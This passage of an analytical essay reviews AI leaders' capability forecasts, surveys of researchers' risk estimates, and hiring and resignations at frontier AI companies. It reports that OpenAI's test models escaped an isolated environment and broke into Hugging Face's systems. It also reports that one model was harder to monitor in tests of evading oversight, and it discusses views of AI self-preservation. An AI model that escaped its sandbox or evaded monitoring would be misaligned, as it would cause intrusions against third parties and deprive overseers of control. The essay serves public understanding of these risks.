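In January 2025 Altman predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. This was about right for programming. By the autumn AI was writing half of Anthropic's merged code, though OpenAI says its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights. Such systems did arrive that year. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. OpenAI described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to Fortune, Altman told the newspaper *Die Welt* in late 2025 that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models that could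 do things people cannot. On a natural reading of that forecast, he was too cautious by about three years.

OpenAI also says it met a dated target. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), Altman said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, defining an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

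This forecast was correct, though OpenAI chose the target, worked towards it for a year and then judged the result itself. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) remarked in *Research acceleration* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, had become the company's "new AGI". A company that can change its goals will tend to have a good record on whichever one it is currently talking about.

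| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human in 2025, or within two years | Too early |
| Altman | January 2025 | First agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | About right, for programming |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Too early |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code in twelve months | Too early |
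| Amodei | March 2025 | AI as capable as Nobel winners in many fields in two to four years (70% to 80% confident) | Open |
| Altman | June 2025 | Systems with novel insights "likely" in 2026 | Right |
| Altman and OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated research intern by September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's measure |
| Altman | Late 2025 | Models that do what people cannot by 2030 | Too late |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI handles most software engineering in six to twelve months | Open |
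| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any individual by the end of 2026, or 2027 | Open |

The leaders were mostly right about the direction and, when they were wrong, usually named a date that was too early. This fits optimism about speed, but it also fits salesmanship, since early dates help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. A founder who names a date he doesn't believe in is misleading people, which is a different fault from overconfidence.

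### How outsiders did

The best comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people to forecast AI, climate, nuclear and biological risks. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to results that AI later achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

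| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so each group made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

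Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who expected fast progress looked like good forecasters of AI in these years, but they weren't better forecasters in general, and the same could be true of the companies' leaders.

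Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the existing trend. Amodei says he does roughly the same thing. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the exponential curves that had predicted today's models also pointed to Nobel-level AI within a few years. So the leaders' successes may come less from insight than from taking such trends seriously when many others didn't.

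Extrapolation still requires a judgement about which trend to use. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete reliably used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. Its best public model could manage 12-hour tasks in early 2026. A year later, that would rise to 39 hours at the old rate, about one working week, or 96 hours at the new rate, more than two working weeks.

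AI improved faster than expected on one mathematics benchmark. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. A few months before the launch, many researchers had told reporters that talk of imminent human-level AI was marketing spin. The FrontierMath results don't refute them, since mathematics is only part of what people do, but their argument can now rely much less on abilities that AI lacks.

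### Whether leaders overrate what AI can become

The computer scientist Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. He writes that nobody knows how to build machines too capable for people to control, or whether such machines are possible, and that larger language models "won't be nearly enough". In his view, the companies avoid this difficulty by saying that AI will improve itself, an idea that futurists have repeated since the 1960s without technical detail.

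Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the forecasting record can't prove Newport wrong. But in his essay he doesn't name any result short of superintelligence that would change his mind, and people who expected language models to stall have been wrong over the past few years. His complaint about missing detail is also out of date. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

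Newport's argument is stronger if what the models lack is judgement. Anthropic admits that its models are much worse at choosing goals than at pursuing them, and says it is "genuinely unclear" whether current methods can close the gap. It also considers the possibility that progress will level off, though it thinks this unlikely.

Newport thinks AI leaders are too sure that they will build superintelligence, and that this belief makes them careless with ordinary systems. Soares and Yudkowsky think the leaders may well build it but are too sure that it will turn out fine. Each capability forecast that comes true weakens Newport's argument and brings the danger that worries Soares and Yudkowsky closer.

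### Why famous forecasts are a biased sample

The table includes these forecasts because people remember them, and people remember bold forecasts. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits Amodei's code forecast, which the blogger had put in his calendar because he suspected it "would make for a laugh". When the day came, he decided that Amodei had been less wrong than he expected. Companies have the opposite bias and draw attention to the targets they hit. Nobody has collected all of the leaders' forecasts, including the dull ones, so their overall success rate is unknown.

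Even a complete list of this length would be weak evidence about whether AI leaders are overconfident. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made ten independent forecasts with 80% confidence would get six or fewer right about one time in eight. The leaders' forecasts also aren't independent, because nearly all depend on how fast language models improve. And most use "may" or "likely" instead of a probability, which makes it hard to tell how confident the speaker was.

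The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides a fuller record because it publicly grades all its own predictions, including the failures. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Its forecasters follow AI for a living, and 48% of their predictions were fully right. That rate doesn't show how well calibrated they were, because it would be excellent for unlikely predictions and poor for near-certain ones.

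Redwood wants AI leaders to publish more short-term forecasts with clear tests, but worries that criticism like its own will discourage them from making specific ones. That would be a loss, because no one can check the timing of a forecast that has no date.

### What a good record on capabilities says about safety

Within months, people could check Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code. No one can check a forecast that people will be able to control a superintelligence until someone builds one, and by then the answer may be too late to be useful. Predictions of disaster have the same problem, since nothing that happens beforehand can prove them wrong.

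Companies do get some feedback about the safety of current models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it tightened its controls. Amodei hopes to learn from such warnings. He said in 2025 that if "model six" is going to be dangerous, some signs should appear in "model five".

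Relying on feedback works if danger grows gradually and stays visible. But according to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. If models keep getting harder to monitor, the feedback will get worse as the danger grows.

A run of safe models is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a company releases ten models without a disaster, and each carries the same risk, that risk could still be as high as 26% per model at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the risk is below the 1 in 100,000 that bridge engineers aim for would take about 300,000 models without a disaster. And the risk presumably isn't the same each time, because each new model is more capable than the last.

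A founder who has been right about capabilities could easily become too confident about safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament offers a partial check on whether forecasting skill carries over. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were. This doesn't show who is right about the long term, but it means a good record on capabilities is little reason to trust a leader's reassurance about danger, or a critic's alarm. The Redwood forecaster, who expects full automation of AI research engineering only around 2032, also puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%.

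Some AI leaders seem to let confidence in one area carry over into another. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "most of the path in front of us is now lit". But the same essay lists solving alignment first among the things still to do, which suggests that a large part of the path is still unclear.

AI leaders have also acknowledged uncertainty about their systems. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that there is "no way to be sure" what a model can do before its release. OpenAI was also cautious when it announced its success with an automated intern, writing that it did not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement and could not assume safety research would keep pace. OpenAI had once aimed to solve the control of superintelligence within four years, and ten months of that period remained when it made the announcement.

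Confidence about capability may instead carry over to safety through the companies' plans. OpenAI says it is building an automated researcher partly because such a system could help solve alignment. The plan depends on treating a forecast about capability as a forecast about safety, on the assumption that if AI can soon do research, it can soon do safety research. Researchers can time code to see whether AI has made it faster, but they have no comparable test of whether a method will control a system that doesn't exist yet. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents'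 solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

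## What AI researchers think about benefits and dangers

We can compare founders' estimates of the risk of catastrophe with those of AI researchers in general, who also understand the technology but have less money at stake. If founders are unusually optimistic about the danger, researchers should be more worried than founders are. The surveys mostly suggest that researchers are less worried.

Most respondents to surveys of AI researchers work at universities, and there appears to be no public survey of a representative sample of staff at frontier AI companies.

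### Researchers and the public

The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes from a team at University College London (UCL). The team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. They collected answers from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and analysed 4,260 of them. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government.

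When the team asked how AI's benefits compare with its risks, 87% of researchers said the benefits were greater or about equal, and 9% said the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. Tech Brew (2025) splits the 87% into 54% who saw more benefits and 33% who thought the two were roughly equal, so the combined figure makes researchers sound more enthusiastic than they were.

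Researchers and the British public disagreed much more about AI's potential benefits than about its potential harms. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year after the public did. However, the team found no substantial differences between British researchers and the others.

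Bao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 2,352 scientists who had published on AI, about 8% of those they contacted. They grouped people by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. A founder who warns about AI while building it may therefore be expressing the most common view among these scientists rather than being hypocritical.

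The Pew Research Center's 2025 report, based on separate surveys of 1,013 AI experts and the public, found that the experts were more optimistic about AI. Both groups wanted more regulation.

Experts are more pessimistic than the public about some dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

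In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The UCL team had asked a different question about speed, so we can't tell how far researchers' views have moved since 2024, but they now seem fairly close to the public's on this subject.

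### Estimates of catastrophe

The best-known figure for researchers' views on extinction comes from the non-profit AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. The team invited about 20,000 authors, and 15% took part.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

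Amodei's 25% and Musk's 10% or 20% are well above that median, though Amodei's figure may also cover lesser disasters. These estimates count against the theory that the people who run AI companies see less danger than their peers do.

Researchers might also give lower figures because they expect less from the technology. As a group, Grace and colleagues' respondents thought there was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Musk and Amodei expect something like that within a few years.

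The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progressed so rapidly that it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. So even when experts assume progress as fast as the founders expect, their median estimate is no higher than Musk's or Amodei's.

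People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders in the field answered a poll before a private meeting about threats to humanity's survival. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the figure includes other causes. A high median was to be expected, because the organisers had invited people who already took such risks seriously. Amodei's figure is also 25%, which is more surprising.

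Experts in another survey gave high estimates for much smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five years at that rate would reach that threshold if AI were responsible for all of it. The experts also rated competition between developers and AI's dangerous capabilities as equally severe risks, at 3.49 out of 5 each.

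| Group | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% (median) |
| Experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Late 2025 | AI's dangerous capabilities cause, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% (median) |
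| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, after slow progress to 2030 | 2% (median) |
| The same experts | May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, after rapid progress to 2030 | 10% (median) |
| The same experts | May to June 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% (median) |

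### Why "3% are most worried" and "the median is 5%" are compatible

The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people answered in their own words. Only 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

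This figure and AI Impacts' 5% measure different things, so one doesn't refute the other. The first is the share of researchers who name a danger as their main worry, and the second is the median estimate of how likely a danger is. Suppose every researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5% and is nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation. They might all name misinformation as their main worry, and the median estimate for extinction would still be 5%. Or suppose 3% of researchers are sure that AI will kill everyone and the other 97% are sure it won't. Then 3% would name extinction and the median would be zero.

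The 3.4% also leaves out some closely related worries. Another 4.0% of answers were about keeping AI aligned or under control, 1.6% were about unspecified dangers, and 1.0% were about people losing their agency or purpose to automation. Some answers fell into several categories, so between 4% and 10% of researchers named at least one of these four worries. At 10%, they would be about as common as worries about malicious use. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, also notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about controlling advanced AI than about extinction.

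Still, it is odd to believe in a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about misinformation. With about 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Someone who gives that estimate but worries more about something else may not trust the estimate, or may worry most about harm they can already see.

Soares and Yudkowsky noticed something similar in founders, who talk about the end of the world without seeming to feel it. Different people answered the two surveys, so we can't be sure that the same researchers hold both views. But if many do, the founders' apparent calm is common in their field, and we don't need founder psychology to explain it.

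### How far to trust the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. The extinction question with the 5% median answer doesn't require that assumption, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

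Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers see extinction as a concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she accepts that researchers' forecasts are often inconsistent and unreliable. The survey and the founders' estimates are therefore decent evidence of what each group believes but poor evidence of how dangerous AI is.

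Another critic, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't explain how AI would cause extinction. AI Impacts did ask some participants, chosen at random, specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general. These probabilities are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Mentioning a particular cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

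Wording had a far larger effect in an earlier study that AI Impacts discusses. Researchers gave participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. AI Impacts notes that this result has appeared only once and that the lower estimates aren't necessarily more reliable. But a founder who gives a percentage in an interview may be just as sensitive to how the question is worded.

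Low response rates are a problem for all these surveys. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The team used answers from 4.3% of the people it emailed.

A low response rate biases a survey most when people's opinions affect whether they answer. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed, which shows that the people most interested in a danger can give a very misleading picture of what everyone else thinks.

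AI Impacts took more care than most to avoid attracting mainly people who were alarmed about AI. Its invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and it paid participants $50. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is good evidence that the result didn't come from a few alarmed volunteers.

The exact median could still be wrong. Suppose that only 30% of the authors who didn't answer would have put the risk at 5% or more, compared with about half of those who did. Then the share of all authors who put it that high would be:

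0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%.

The true median would be below 5%, but a third of the field would still see a substantial chance of disaster.

The age of both surveys is now a bigger problem than bias. Researchers answered them in 2023 and 2024, before companies released models trained to reason at length. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote its FAQ.

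### What divides researchers

Researchers disagree about AI's dangers largely because they disagree about what AI can become. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed). Those who disagreed worried more about hype (10%, compared with 2%).

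Researchers who believe in AGI tend to be both more enthusiastic and more fearful, but the fear is much less common. If AI companies mainly attract people who think AGI is inevitable, their workforce will be keener on speed and include a few more people who fear extinction. This gives some support to the idea that selection makes companies less cautious. Selection could have this effect without anyone being overconfident, since believing that AGI is inevitable may be reasonable.

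For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that humans can control and switch off, while people in the other saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

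The people who saw AI as a tool wanted AGI sooner and knew less about research on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Field concludes that better communication of basic concepts would help. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the link between knowledge and worry doesn't show that reading makes people worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. In AI Impacts' much larger survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates that were similar to everyone else's or only somewhat higher.

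Field's respondents were also less divided than the two clusters suggest. Although 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They may think the danger is smaller than people generally claim but still large enough to work on.

Researchers have been more doubtful than company leaders about how far current methods can go. In a survey of 475 AAAI members published in 2025, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Asked to choose, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Frontier companies have spent enormous sums on the view that scaling can produce AGI. Progress since the survey has fit the leaders' view better, but the AAAI members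 could still be right, because companies have changed their training methods as well as making models larger.

This makes it hard to call the leaders overconfident in general. They have expected more from AI than most researchers did, and several have also given higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe. If they are too hopeful, it is probably about their own ability to prevent a catastrophe, and none of these surveys covered that.

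### People who work in AI companies

Company researchers seem slightly less worried than academics. In the UCL survey, they were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Yet Karanam found that about 3% of each group named existential risk as their main worry. Company researchers were more likely to worry about hype (7% compared with 4%) and jobs (9% compared with 7%).

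Field asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Fewer than 20 of the respondents worked in industry, so the gap between them and the academics could easily be due to chance.

Neither survey provides much evidence about frontier companies, because "industry" covers every firm that employs AI researchers. Someone who builds fraud detection software for a bank counts the same as someone who trains OpenAI's latest model. Only nine of Saeri and colleagues' 272 experts worked at frontier companies.

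In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to help develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. Many people at these companies are therefore concerned, but the petition doesn't show what employees who didn't sign it think.

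### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile accuracy gives a reason to expect a technology's makers to be less sure of it than other people are. He found that the engineers who worked on guidance systems were fairly uncertain about them, because they knew how messy the tests and calculations were. People one step away, who relied on the systems but didn't make them, were the most certain. Critics and people committed to rival technologies were also uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a plot of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

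O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports a similar idea, that "distance lends enchantment", because the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. But the results they report don't test this. They show that researchers disagree, and people can disagree without being uncertain. The respondents also don't vary much in their distance from AI, because 95% said their job mostly or somewhat involved it.

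Bao and colleagues classed the views of 45.9% of the public as ambiguous, compared with 28.8% of scientists. If ambiguous views reflect uncertainty, people far from the technology are less sure about it than those who study it, as MacKenzie's theory predicts.

National security officials are plausibly one step away from AI development, since many use or oversee AI without building it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey from April to July 2026, in which respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. This also fits the theory, although the outcome they were confident about is worrying.

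A good test would need the views of the engineers who train frontier models, but nobody has surveyed them properly. It is also unclear whether their doubts would make them more or less worried. An engineer who sees a model fail every day might conclude that superintelligence is a long way off and worry less, or that the safety methods are just as unreliable and worry more.

If the theory holds for AI, the most certain people should be executives, investors and officials. Some of the leaders' statements fit, though it would be easy to find others that don't. For example, Legg, who trained as a researcher, gave a range from 5% to 50%, while Nadella and Huang, whose companies supply the developers with money and chips, flatly dismissed the danger.

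A better test would be to ask engineers, their executives and outside academics the same questions about near-term progress, and have each give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. If executives gave narrower ranges than their engineers and the answers fell outside those ranges more often, that would be stronger evidence of executive overconfidence than any of these surveys provides.

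## Who joins, stays at and leaves the leading AI companies

Nobody has properly surveyed the people who work at frontier AI companies, but their decisions to join, stay or leave are some evidence of what they believe. If people who expect AI to go well are more likely to apply, get hired and stay, a company's staff could become more hopeful on average without anyone changing their mind.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

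In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a model of how an organisation's staff become more alike over time. People apply to organisations where they expect to fit in (attraction), organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Schneider predicted that this growing similarity would eventually make an organisation ingrown and resistant to change.

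Jackson and Chung (2008) argue in *The People Make the Place Complicated* that other forces push organisations towards variety. They report that differences among staff can increase conflict and turnover, but are also associated with more innovation and better strategic decisions. A company of like-minded people may therefore run smoothly but make poor strategic decisions.

Researchers have found that people in the same organisation tend to be alike, but there is only indirect support for the model's claim that founders have lasting effects through this cycle. *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1989) tested the attraction step by giving people job offers from two organisations and asking them to accept one. People who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement, but not in the other motives measured.

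Schneider was also writing mainly about personality, whereas the worry about AI companies concerns beliefs about danger. Jackson and Chung warn that researchers can mistake a conflict between occupational groups for a clash of personalities. Observers of AI companies could make the same mistake. If several safety researchers resign, the reason may be that they were more worried than their colleagues, or that their team kept losing arguments with product teams over computing and status.

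### Why people join, and whom the companies hire

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible, or that nobody should build it, has little reason to apply. So the mission probably attracts people who expect powerful AI and think it can turn out well, though they may differ widely on how likely a good outcome is.

Amodei writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an interest in promoting this account and gives no figures, but some individual cases fit it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who later resigned from Anthropic, had moved there from OpenAI in search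 of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026).

*New York Magazine* interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A Chinese account of the interviews, Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), says they knew about the risks all along and that the danger was even a reason for joining. They later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Their accounts conflict with the idea that the companies attract people who don't see the danger, although eight people who quit can't represent the thousands who stayed.

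There is much less evidence about how AI companies select employees. Mowshowitz writes that getting a job at Anthropic requires cultural fit, and worries that candidates praise its responsible practices because they think this will help them. If so, interviewers who screen for belief in the mission will hire some people who only claim to believe in it, along with those who do. There are no public figures on how many applicants AI companies reject for doubting the mission, or for worrying too much or too little about safety.

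### Pay and equity

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which can affect who joins and who stays. Suppose a company offers two engineers $300,000 each in shares at its current valuation. One expects the company to triple in value, so she values the shares at $900,000. The other expects it to lose half its value, so he values them at $150,000. She is more likely to accept. Paying in shares would select for confidence in the company's commercial success rather than in its safety. Nobody seems to have measured this effect at AI companies.

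Shares also reward people for staying. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's staff must work there for six months before their shares vest. He left after four months and gave up all of his. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

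His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but most people who stay haven't shown that they are insincere. An employee who is terrified of AI and has a mortgage may wait for the next vesting date before resigning. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety left after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. So shares may delay resignations more than they prevent them.

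Money can also affect what people say after they leave. Huxiu reports that companies have sometimes let departing employees keep their vested shares only if they promise not to disparage the company. The public record of resignations is therefore incomplete and probably leaves out some of the angriest people.

### Departures up to 2024

In the first big departure from a frontier AI company over its direction, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. This probably left OpenAI with a staff that was less worried about the risks of AI on average. It also gave worried researchers another place to apply, so the two companies may have become more different.

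Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, left the company in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation if they spoke about risks. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

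People who resign over safety often continue to work on frontier AI. Leike still works at a company that builds it, and Sutskever started his own. Such moves affect where worried people work more than how many of them work on frontier AI.

### The employees' letter

Two years later, many more employees spoke publicly, this time with their employers' support. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control. Competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore asks the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, though it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

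A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from the first day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories include Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Sutskever. Joshua Achiam, who testified that Musk had called him a jackass for worrying about a race, also signed.

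In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes that evening's count of signatures by company, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees were three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. We would expect this if worried people prefer to work at Anthropic. But Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so an employee there risked little by signing and may have felt some pressure to. The staff numbers include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. The 96% of staff at these companies who hadn't signed by that evening may have disagreed, been too busy or not yet heard of the letter.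 Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people.

Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories hid their names, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. Some may value their privacy, but others may have thought that voicing worries about AI publicly could still hurt their careers.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

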